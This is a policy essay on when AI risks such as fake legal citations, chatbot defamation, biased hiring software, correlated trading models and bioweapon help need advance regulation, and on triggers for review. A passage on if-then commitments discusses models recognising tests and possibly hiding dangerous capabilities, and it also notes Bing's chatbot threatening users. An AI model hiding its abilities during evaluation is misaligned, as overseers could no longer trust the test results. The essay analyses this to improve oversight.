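The questions about suing and about remedies in practice overlap, but they can have different answers. The first, whether victims can sue and collect, depends on the size of their losses and the defendant's money. The second depends on the legal system, including immunities, waivers, slow courts and agencies that don't enforce the law. For example, a company may have enough money to pay damages but be legally immune from claims.

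Correlation between failures is a factor to weigh, but it shouldn't alone decide whether to regulate a risk in advance, because many simultaneous failures can still be minor, as when a faulty update breaks thousands of spam filters. Doubt about how to write a good rule shouldn't alone decide it either. Such doubt is a reason to choose a simpler rule, and sometimes to wait.

The test doesn't match history in every case. Spaceflight fails the question about remedies because passengers have waived most of their claims, yet the restraint in regulating it has lasted. Congress should have kept the passengers' right to sue. The waivers have done little visible harm so far because no passenger has died.

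### Invented citations in court filings

Chatbots sometimes make up court decisions, and lawyers have copied them into court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for this. A public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 similar cases worldwide by November 2025.

The answers to almost all the questions favor leaving this risk without advance regulation. The other side's lawyer can catch a fake case by looking it up, and the lawyer who signed the document is responsible for it. Judges can impose fines without waiting for a separate lawsuit.

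The risk of legal chatbots inventing court cases can safely be left to after-the-fact remedies, even though fines haven't stopped the problem and courts don't always catch it. A Georgia trial judge relied on cases that didn't exist when issuing a divorce order, but an appeals court threw the order out in 2025. A special licence for legal chatbots would add little to a lawyer's existing duty to check citations.

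### Defamatory output

False accusations by chatbots are harder to notice, because an answer may go to only one user and the person it accuses may never see it. Having only one reader also limits the damage, unless that reader believes the accusation or repeats it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist who received ChatGPT's accusation checked it and didn't believe it.

Other errors cause larger losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI-written search summary containing the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. Someone in that position can identify the defendant, save a copy of the statement and collect damages from a company that can pay.

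Legislatures can reasonably hold off on regulating false statements that AI models make about real people, as long as they don't extend Section 230's immunity to text that a model composes. Developers couldn't follow a rule that required them to verify every sentence about a real person. A duty to correct a specific error after a complaint would be much easier to follow, and it would have helped Kenneth Zeran in 1995.

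### Biased hiring tools

More than 80% of American employers use some form of AI to screen job applicants, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Losing a job opportunity can be serious, but it isn't a catastrophe. Money can make up for much of the harm, and the main difficulty is noticing it.

A rejected applicant can't tell from one decision whether a tool is biased, because detecting bias requires comparing many decisions. Suppose a tool passes 30% of applicants under 40 but only 24% of equally qualified older ones. An investigator would need results for about 850 people in each group, which no applicant has, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance.

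**Mobley v. Workday.** Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and received only rejections, often within minutes. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology evaluates applicants only on their qualifications. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

The plaintiffs have done well on the law. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 that they could join his age claim. Workday had speculated that this might include hundreds of millions of people, but she answered that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (People of Color in Tech, 2026). In March 2026 she held that the federal law on age discrimination covers job applicants (HR Dive). In June she let claims under California law proceed.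 *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman and colleagues) explains that under this ruling Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not the employers are liable.

Getting evidence has been harder. In May 2026, the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data from disclosure to the plaintiffs, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The plaintiffs also couldn't get other employers' applicant records from Workday, because its contracts say that those employers own the records (CDF Labor Law, *AI Hiring Litigation*, 2026). The plaintiffs can demand the records from the employers directly, but some employers they asked told them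 to go to Workday.

They do have some information to use, because Workday had to hand over records about its own workforce and, according to PYMNTS, the historical data behind its bias audits.

After the ruling, Maatman and colleagues advised companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction to keep the results confidential. One of the judge's reasons for the ruling was that Workday hadn't submitted its data to a regulator. A legislature could therefore probably make such results easier to obtain by requiring companies to file them with a regulator.

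On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider classes that could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company says there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined, and that it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing is on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). If Workday wins, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few would find it worthwhile.

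More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so one biased feature could hurt applicants to many employers at once. Workday answers that each customer chooses and configures its own features, which would make failures less uniform.

Public enforcement has weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, supported Mobley early in the case. It later deleted the guidance it had cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal results even if nobody meant to discriminate. Mobley's case relies on that theory, and private plaintiffs can still use it, but they lack an agency's power to investigate.

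Colorado tried to regulate algorithmic discrimination in advance. Its 2024 act required developers to use "reasonable care" against it, with risk-management programmes and impact assessments (Curl and Rozenshtein). Businesses criticised these duties as too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and a court blocked enforcement. Legislators then replaced the act before it took effect.

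The replacement passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies it to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers lending, housing and several other fields as well as jobs. For hiring, these are the main duties:

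- Employers must tell applicants when software will materially influence a decision about them.
- After a rejection, employers have 30 days to explain the software's role and how to request more information, such as who developed it.
- Rejected applicants can correct factual errors. They can also ask for review by a person with the power to change the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
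- Developers must tell employers what the software is for, what kinds of data trained it and what its known limits are.
- Developers and employers must keep records of their compliance for three years.

Under the act, using software is also no excuse for discrimination. In a discrimination suit, the developer and the employer are each liable for their own share of the fault, and they generally can't use a contract to pass that liability to each other.

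California's rules on automated decisions begin the same day but cover less software. They apply only when software makes a decision without real human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer whose recruiters properly review a tool's rankings could be subject to Colorado's rules but not California's.

The duties in Colorado's new act will help a rejected applicant find out that software played a part in the decision and who made the software, but not whether it rejects older people more often. The act dropped the impact assessments, and it doesn't require anyone to compare results by age, race or sex.

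Enforcement may also be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing them. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one employee's time. The duties apply for only half of that year, but the sum is still very small for a law that covers seven fields.

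The attorney general's draft rules have drawn complaints from both sides. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group. He wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and a published estimate of what the rules will cost businesses. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

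New York City requires annual bias audits with published results, which Colorado left out, but it has enforced the requirement poorly. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that auditors had found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city had found only one among the same companies. An audit can also miss bias. Sellers cites Stanford research showing that a tool can pass on its overall numbers and still systematically screen out some groups.

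Harm from hiring tools can go unnoticed, so they fail that part of the test and existing remedies alone aren't enough. But a strict design rule might impose the wrong definition of fairness. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which conflict. Colorado should add a duty to record results by group and report them to the attorney general, without requiring any one definition. It would also need to pay someone to read the reports.

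### Where people disagree about hiring

Two people applying the test to hiring could agree that bias is hard to see and that one tool can affect many employers, but disagree about whether remedies exist in practice.

Decades-old discrimination laws have been applied to new software without amendment, and thousands of people have joined the case. Lawsuits may already be changing behaviour. CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, tells them to test their tools regularly for unequal results.

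The other could answer that by the March hearing the case will have lasted about four years without a ruling on whether anyone suffered discrimination. Meanwhile, companies have kept using the tools and the federal government has cut back enforcement. Both descriptions are accurate. The two sides disagree about whether the plaintiffs will get enough evidence to reach a judgment, which is a prediction, and about how long rejected applicants should have to wait, which is a value judgment.

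Supporters and opponents of stricter rules may also be comparing hiring software with different alternatives. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restricting it could mean going back to human recruiters, who have their own biases. A tool could be unfair to older applicants and still treat them better than the recruiters it replaced. Checking this would require results by group for both the tool and the recruiters, so each side has a reason to want the same records.

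### Trading and credit systems that fail together

Automated trading can go wrong faster than any court or agency can respond. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss that afternoon. American exchanges now pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply.

Credit systems fail more slowly and less visibly. If many banks rely on the same model and it underestimates how many borrowers will default in a recession, their losses will come at the same time, as AIG's did. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that widespread use of a few AI models could lead financial firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, though this is so far mostly a forecast.

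A large enough failure could cause a financial crisis, so this risk shouldn't be left to lawsuits. But banks and exchanges already face extensive advance regulation, and a new AI licence might duplicate it. Regulators still need information about which firms depend on the same models. They should require large financial firms to report which outside models they rely on for trading and lending, and then test what would happen if a shared model failed. An AI tool that helps a single small lender draft letters doesn't need this reporting or testing.

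### Help with biological weapons

A chatbot that helped someone cause a pandemic could contribute to millions of deaths, and no developer could pay for the harm. The risk fails the first question and so does not qualify to be left without advance regulation, even though its probability is disputed.

The evidence from 2025 is mixed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. That summer, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The trial is better evidence of what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about today's much stronger models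 or about people who already have training.

Rules are hard to target well because, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, a model's detailed knowledge of virology could help someone develop a weapon or a vaccine, so a ban on discussing viruses would do real damage. It would be better to require developers of the most capable models to test for dangerous assistance, restrict it to verified researchers and protect the model weights from theft. Governments can also require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their orders and customers, which protects people even if a buyer has used an unregulated model.

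### Do such tests favour industry?

Critics of cost-benefit analysis object that companies can easily count what a rule costs them, while harms spread over many people are hard to count. An official who weighs the two may treat the uncounted harm as zero.

In hiring, for example, Colorado could ask businesses for their compliance costs, but estimating the harm to applicants would take data that employers and software companies hold. According to court filings that Sellers cites, Workday's tools were used to reject about 1.1 billion applications. If one in a thousand of those rejections was wrongful, there were about 1.1 million wrongful rejections, and hardly any would be worth a lawsuit.

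The six questions reduce this bias but don't remove it. Under them, harm that nobody can see counts against leaving a risk without advance regulation, and a large estimate of benefits can't cancel it. But officials still have to judge whether victims can sue and whether a rule is well aimed, and industry groups can usually afford to send them more evidence than applicants can.

Benefits can be hard to count too. An applicant doesn't know that software helped her when a prejudiced recruiter would have rejected her, and nobody campaigns for a product that a rule kept off the market. The best answer to both problems is to make whoever holds the data measure the harms and benefits. If a company refuses, officials should assume the harm would go unnoticed.

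## Signals for ending restraint

The answers to the six questions can change, for example when a chatbot gains users or abilities, or when a company that could have paid damages goes bankrupt. A government that leaves a risk without advance regulation should therefore say beforehand what would trigger a review. A trigger is a chosen event, measurement or date that starts or permits reclassification.

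### Kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | A serious injury on a US commercial space flight | The FAA | Permitted: the FAA may write a rule |
| Near miss | An unplanned event on such a flight that puts someone on board at high risk | The FAA | Permitted |
| Measured capability | A model trained with more than 10^25 calculations in the EU | The AI Act presumes systemic risk, but the developer can object | Mostly automatic |
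| Scale of use | A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU | The European Commission, from the platform's figures | Mostly automatic: extra duties start four months after designation |
| Failure of remedies | Insurers dropping terrorism cover after September 2001 | The US Congress | Nothing fixed beforehand; Congress created a public backstop in 2002 |
| Fixed date | The yearly check of the EU's high-risk list | The European Commission | Review only |

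A harmful event is the easiest trigger to recognise, but it comes too late for the first victims. Near misses come earlier and are usually more common, but they can only serve as a signal if someone reports them. The EU's threshold for AI models is based on the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Scale of use is easy to measure, and the same defect hurts more people as a product spreads.

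A policy of waiting relies on lawsuits and insurance, so officials need to notice when either stops working, and legislators give this too little attention. Courts could report each year how many suits over AI harm they dismissed because nobody could identify a defendant. Insurers may give an earlier warning, since they have to judge future losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer may use this wording only because it lacks the data to set a price, so an exclusion is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove danger. If most insurers adopt the exclusion, though, people harmed by small companies will be less likely to collect compensation.

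An automatic response takes effect even when officials are busy, reluctant or under pressure, but it also takes effect when the measurement is misleading. Kolt and colleagues observe that the main AI laws and frameworks provide for changes but don't specify what information should prompt them. It is unclear, for example, how much evidence the EU would need to add a use to its high-risk list under Article 7. They see advantages in this vagueness, because nobody can list every contingency.

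An information duty can start automatically, since a false alarm creates only some paperwork. For licences and bans, it would be better if the trigger only required the agency to decide whether to act. The agency might have 90 days either to act or to publish its reasons for not acting. The spaceflight Act has no such deadline, so the FAA didn't have to decide anything after the SpaceShipTwo crash.

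### What harmless experience proves

Companies often defend a product by pointing to millions of uses without a known accident. Simple arithmetic shows how much such a record proves. Suppose each use has the same small probability p of causing harm, and one use doesn't affect another. The chance of seeing no harm in n uses is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the true rate p were higher than 3/n, a clean record would be unlikely, so statisticians treat 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate.

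The bound assumes that officials would hear about every harm. If they hear about only a share d, it rises to

3/(dn)

After 30 million uses with no reported harm, a service's rate of harm is probably below 1 in 10 million if all harms are reported. If only a tenth are reported, the rate is probably below 1 in 1 million. If the service grew to 100 million uses a day, the first limit would allow up to 10 harms a day and the second up to 100.

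A short record of success is weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions. It says this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes couldn't rule out, at 95% confidence, a chance of disaster as high as 28% on each flight.

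Even a long safety record can be too short to judge a rare harm. In 2024, about 1.2 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By this method, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than average.

The formula also depends on future uses resembling past ones. A company may replace the model, or customers may start using it for something riskier. A lending model that has worked through five years of economic growth hasn't been tested in a recession. Officials should restart the count after a major change, or at least give the older record less weight.

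They can estimate d by checking one source against another. If hospitals know of 50 injuries involving a product and the company's reports include five of them, the company is probably reporting about a tenth of such injuries.

### The cost of a slow response

A rule takes time to write, pass and enforce, and harm can grow in the meantime. If harm doubles every six months and a rule takes 24 months to bind, harm will double four times, which makes it sixteen times larger. Officials who want to keep harm below some tolerable level must therefore start when it reaches a sixteenth of that level. In general,

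trigger level = tolerable level ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Months until the rule binds | Growth if harm doubles every six months | Where the trigger must sit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 1/2 of the tolerable level |
| 12 | 4 times | 1/4 |
| 24 | 16 times | 1/16 |
| 36 | 64 times | 1/64 |

A delay of 24 months is realistic. California's companion chatbot law took effect about 22 months after Sewell Setzer died, which was quick for a legislature.

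Low triggers are hard to use when reporting is poor. Suppose officials would tolerate at most 160 serious injuries a month. With a 24-month delay, they must start acting when injuries reach 10 a month. If companies report a tenth of injuries, officials will see an average of one report a month at that point. More than a third of months will have no reports, so officials could easily miss the signal or react to random variation.

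Harm rarely keeps doubling for long, because a product eventually runs out of new users. But when harm does spread this way, Kolt and colleagues argue, each delay multiplies the damage, while the burdens of acting early often only add up steadily. They suggest, for example, that regulators might tighten safety standards after interim test results show a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results. The argument is sound for temporary measures that impose little burden. It is weaker for a ban on something useful, which can do a lot of harm if the alarm is false.

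Shortening the delay is usually better than lowering the trigger. If officials draft the rule in advance, so that it takes effect in six months instead of 24, they can wait until harm reaches half the tolerable level. They will then have eight times as many cases to learn from.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The United States has tried to collect this kind of evidence for cars. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes. The companies included carmakers and software, robotics and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA already had the power to demand this information, so it didn't need a new law.

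The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving at least some of the time. Driver assistance systems steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company must report a crash if it was serious enough and the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's older reporting rules didn't identify cars with these systems, and companies reported a death only if somebody blamed a defect.

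NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain the changes.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Minor crash of a car that drives itself | Report every one monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or in some other cases, such as when the car hit something |
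| Crash with driver assistance on, where the only serious result is a tow-away | Report | No report |
| Month without crashes | Confirm that there were none | Nothing |

The longer deadline was reasonable. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most notable crashes.

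NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file about 9,600 reports a year, taking 19,208 hours of work in total, down from an earlier estimate of 31,319. That is about 175 hours per company, and the duty is cheap, with labour costing the whole industry about $2.4 million a year. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) says that one of President Trump's transition teams had nevertheless reportedly recommended eliminating the order. The group welcomed the order's survival but said that the revision did little about underreporting.

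**Missing mileage data.** The reports can't show how safe the cars are because they give neither n nor d. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to say how many vehicles they have or how far these travel. Some carmakers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, while others receive data from the car almost immediately, so a company with better sensors can look more dangerous than its competitors. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reports that the agency planned a permanent rule that might require fleet sizes and miles. In May 2026, however, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for the time being. Reporting the miles driven each month would cost companies very little and make the other figures far more useful.

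On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports and first described it in a report on 3 November.

Cruise had given NHTSA a video of the whole incident before filing the first report, but the agency still found that the reports broke the order. Cruise paid $1.5 million and agreed to report its miles, software updates and traffic violations every 90 days, so NHTSA obtained the missing figures from one company through a settlement. In a criminal case, Cruise also admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern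 District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

California acted much faster than the federal government. Three weeks after the crash, the state's motor vehicle department took away Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune (2024)). California could withdraw permission because driverless cars needed a state permit. The federal order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), only requires reports, and the agency can decide whether to investigate no matter how many crashes occur.

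The Cruise case also shows a weakness of triggers that depend on a company's own account, since a company that expects trouble has a reason to leave things out. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is now about $139 million, but a company may pay far less. Independent sources, such as police reports and cameras, help keep companies honest.

NHTSA is now preparing safety rules for how automated vehicles behave, prompted by incidents described in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Robotaxis have also obstructed emergency crews. The agency plans tests of specific driving skills and wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term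 ends in January 2029, seven and a half years after the first reporting order.

Many of these incidents were near misses, which the order doesn't cover. It defines a crash as a physical impact, so Waymo doesn't have to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Cameras on the buses recorded many of the cases in Austin, Texas. NHTSA can still investigate such behaviour when it learns of it, but a good trigger would include near misses from the start.

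### Bringing medical software back under review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of medical software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA no longer reviews them before sale. One kind is decision support, which suggests a diagnosis or treatment to a doctor. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the conditions for this exemption. For example, the software can't analyse medical images, and it must let doctors check the basis for its advice so they don't rely mainly on the software.

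The Act also lets the government reverse the exemption for decision support, patient records and software that stores or displays medical data. To do so, the health secretary must find that a software function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must consider how likely and severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far it supports a professional's own judgement, whether the professional can review the basis for its output, and who will use it and where. The secretary must then publish the evidence and a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comment before the order becomes final.

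This trigger is better than the one in the spaceflight Act because nothing has to go wrong first. It also lets the government act on one function without reopening the whole law. Like the spaceflight trigger, it permits action but doesn't require it. The FDA doesn't appear to have used it.

Its main weakness is a lack of information. Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but that duty doesn't cover software that Congress has removed from the definition of a device. The Act requires a public report every two years on the risks and benefits of the exempt software, but those reports can draw only on available evidence. An annual count of serious errors from hospitals and developers would give officials a better basis for using the power.

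Recent policy has moved the other way. On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support. Under the new version, it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter notes that the agency doesn't define that term. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA also dropped its discussion of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, and of whether the doctor had to decide quickly. Both factors used to count when the agency decided whether software merely supported a doctor's decision.

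One argument for the change is that it makes little sense to require software to list several treatments if only one is suitable. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that weren't in the statute. But a doctor with two minutes to decide can't do much checking, and a single confident answer makes checking less likely.

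Restoring oversight also requires more procedure than loosening it did. To bring exempt software back under review, the government must publish its evidence and invite comments. The FDA issued the looser guidance without asking for comments, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA could withdraw the guidance just as quickly, but that would affect only software that is still legally a device.

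### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a rule or promise that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. For AI, it usually means that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, its developer must have certain protections in place before going further. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the developer might have to limit that help to verified researchers and protect the model weights against skilled thieves.

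Conditional rules, which Winter and Bullock recommend, shorten the delay in responding because people agree on the response before they need it. Someone who doubts that models will become dangerous can accept a conditional rule more easily than an immediate one, since they expect the condition never to be met.

AI companies already commit voluntarily to stricter protections when a model meets certain conditions. In May 2025 Anthropic applied such protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could. This condition is sensible, because a developer that had to prove the danger first could release the model without the protections while tests continued. But a company can rewrite its own commitment, and it usually runs the tests that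 determine whether the condition applies. A law could require an outside evaluator to run them.

A harder problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a group of humans. The models were from early 2025, and later ones are much more capable.

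A model might behave better than usual or hide an ability if it picks up cues that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test would find it 90% of the time if the model performed at full ability. A clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If a dangerous model would hide the capability half the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 12%. Hidden abilities, like unreported injuries, make a lack of observed problems weaker evidence of safety.

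Researchers can reduce the problem by training a copy of the model to do its best on the dangerous task, or by making tests more like real use. Neither is certain to work, so a commitment for powerful models should set the threshold some way below the dangerous level. It should also treat evidence that a model is holding back as a failed test, and include a second trigger based on incidents in real use.

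### How much evidence to demand

People who agree on a trigger can still disagree about how much evidence it should require. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong proof before any regulation favours whoever controls the evidence, and AI companies decide what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. AI companies also fund or employ many of the people who study AI. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. Liability can also discourage companies from recording problems. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a defect may later help a plaintiff.

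Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring registration, risk assessments or incident reports. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

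The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against basing policy on speculative estimates. They write in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that, for the risk from AI as capable as people, "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but nobody has a record of similar AI catastrophes. Experts can therefore give very different probabilities, and a government that acts on the highest one may needlessly restrict useful technology. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before it justifies "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticise this paper.

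Casper and colleagues point out that five of that article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had business ties it didn't disclose. The authors should have disclosed them, but the ties don't refute the argument. The history of tobacco also doesn't show that people who ask for evidence about AI are acting in bad faith. Casper and colleagues themselves describe the group as diverse.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also call for incident reporting and monitoring, though they don't say how regulators should bring these about. In later work, Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that reduce uncertainty. California took a similar approach. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires plans and reports.

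The remaining disagreement is about costly restrictions on dangers that have never occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a precise probability of catastrophe would be mostly guesswork, but an if-then rule doesn't need one, because it is triggered by what a model can do. Casper and colleagues are right that cheap reporting duties need little evidence, as the crash reports for cars show. But some of their 15 measures, such as outside risk assessments, cost more, and a government should ask for somewhat better evidence before imposing those on smaller companies.

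### Signals for loosening rules

Rules also need triggers for relaxing them, since companies rarely get a quick answer when they ask for an exception. ICLE cites General Motors, which asked NHTSA in January 2018 to exempt a self-driving car from some safety standards. The agency took 15 months to invite public comment and still hadn't decided when the company withdrew the request in 2020.

Several signals suggest that a rule should be looser:

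- **Its assumptions are out of date.** American safety standards require a brake pedal, which is useless in a car that no person will ever drive. NHTSA has proposed dropping the pedal for such cars while keeping the same standard for how well they brake.
- **A long record limits the possible harm.** If officials will tolerate one serious harm in a million uses, and hear about half of all harms, they need about six million harmless uses before relaxing the rule.
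- **Officials don't use what they collect.** NHTSA stopped requiring duplicate crash reports because they rarely helped and sometimes caused confusion.
- **Other protection has improved.** Insurers may start offering cover at a reasonable price, or a court may settle who is liable.

If no harm occurs under a rule, the rule may be preventing it or may be unnecessary. An agency can find out by relaxing the rule for a few companies or in one region first, and comparing the results with those where the rule still applies. This works only if harm would show up quickly and the agency can restore the rule.

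ICLE recommends that AI rules expire on a set date and that agencies review them regularly. Expiry forces legislators to look at a rule again, but it also lets a busy or divided legislature end a useful protection by doing nothing. For a rule against irreversible harm, it would be safer to require a review and keep the rule in force until someone decides to change it. Automatic expiry makes more sense for a burdensome rule against minor harm.

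Officials should usually remove reporting duties last, because they need the reports to find out whether loosening the other rules was a mistake. NHTSA's crash reporting order expires in April 2028 unless the agency renews it, and the agency probably won't have finished its new rules on driving behaviour by then.
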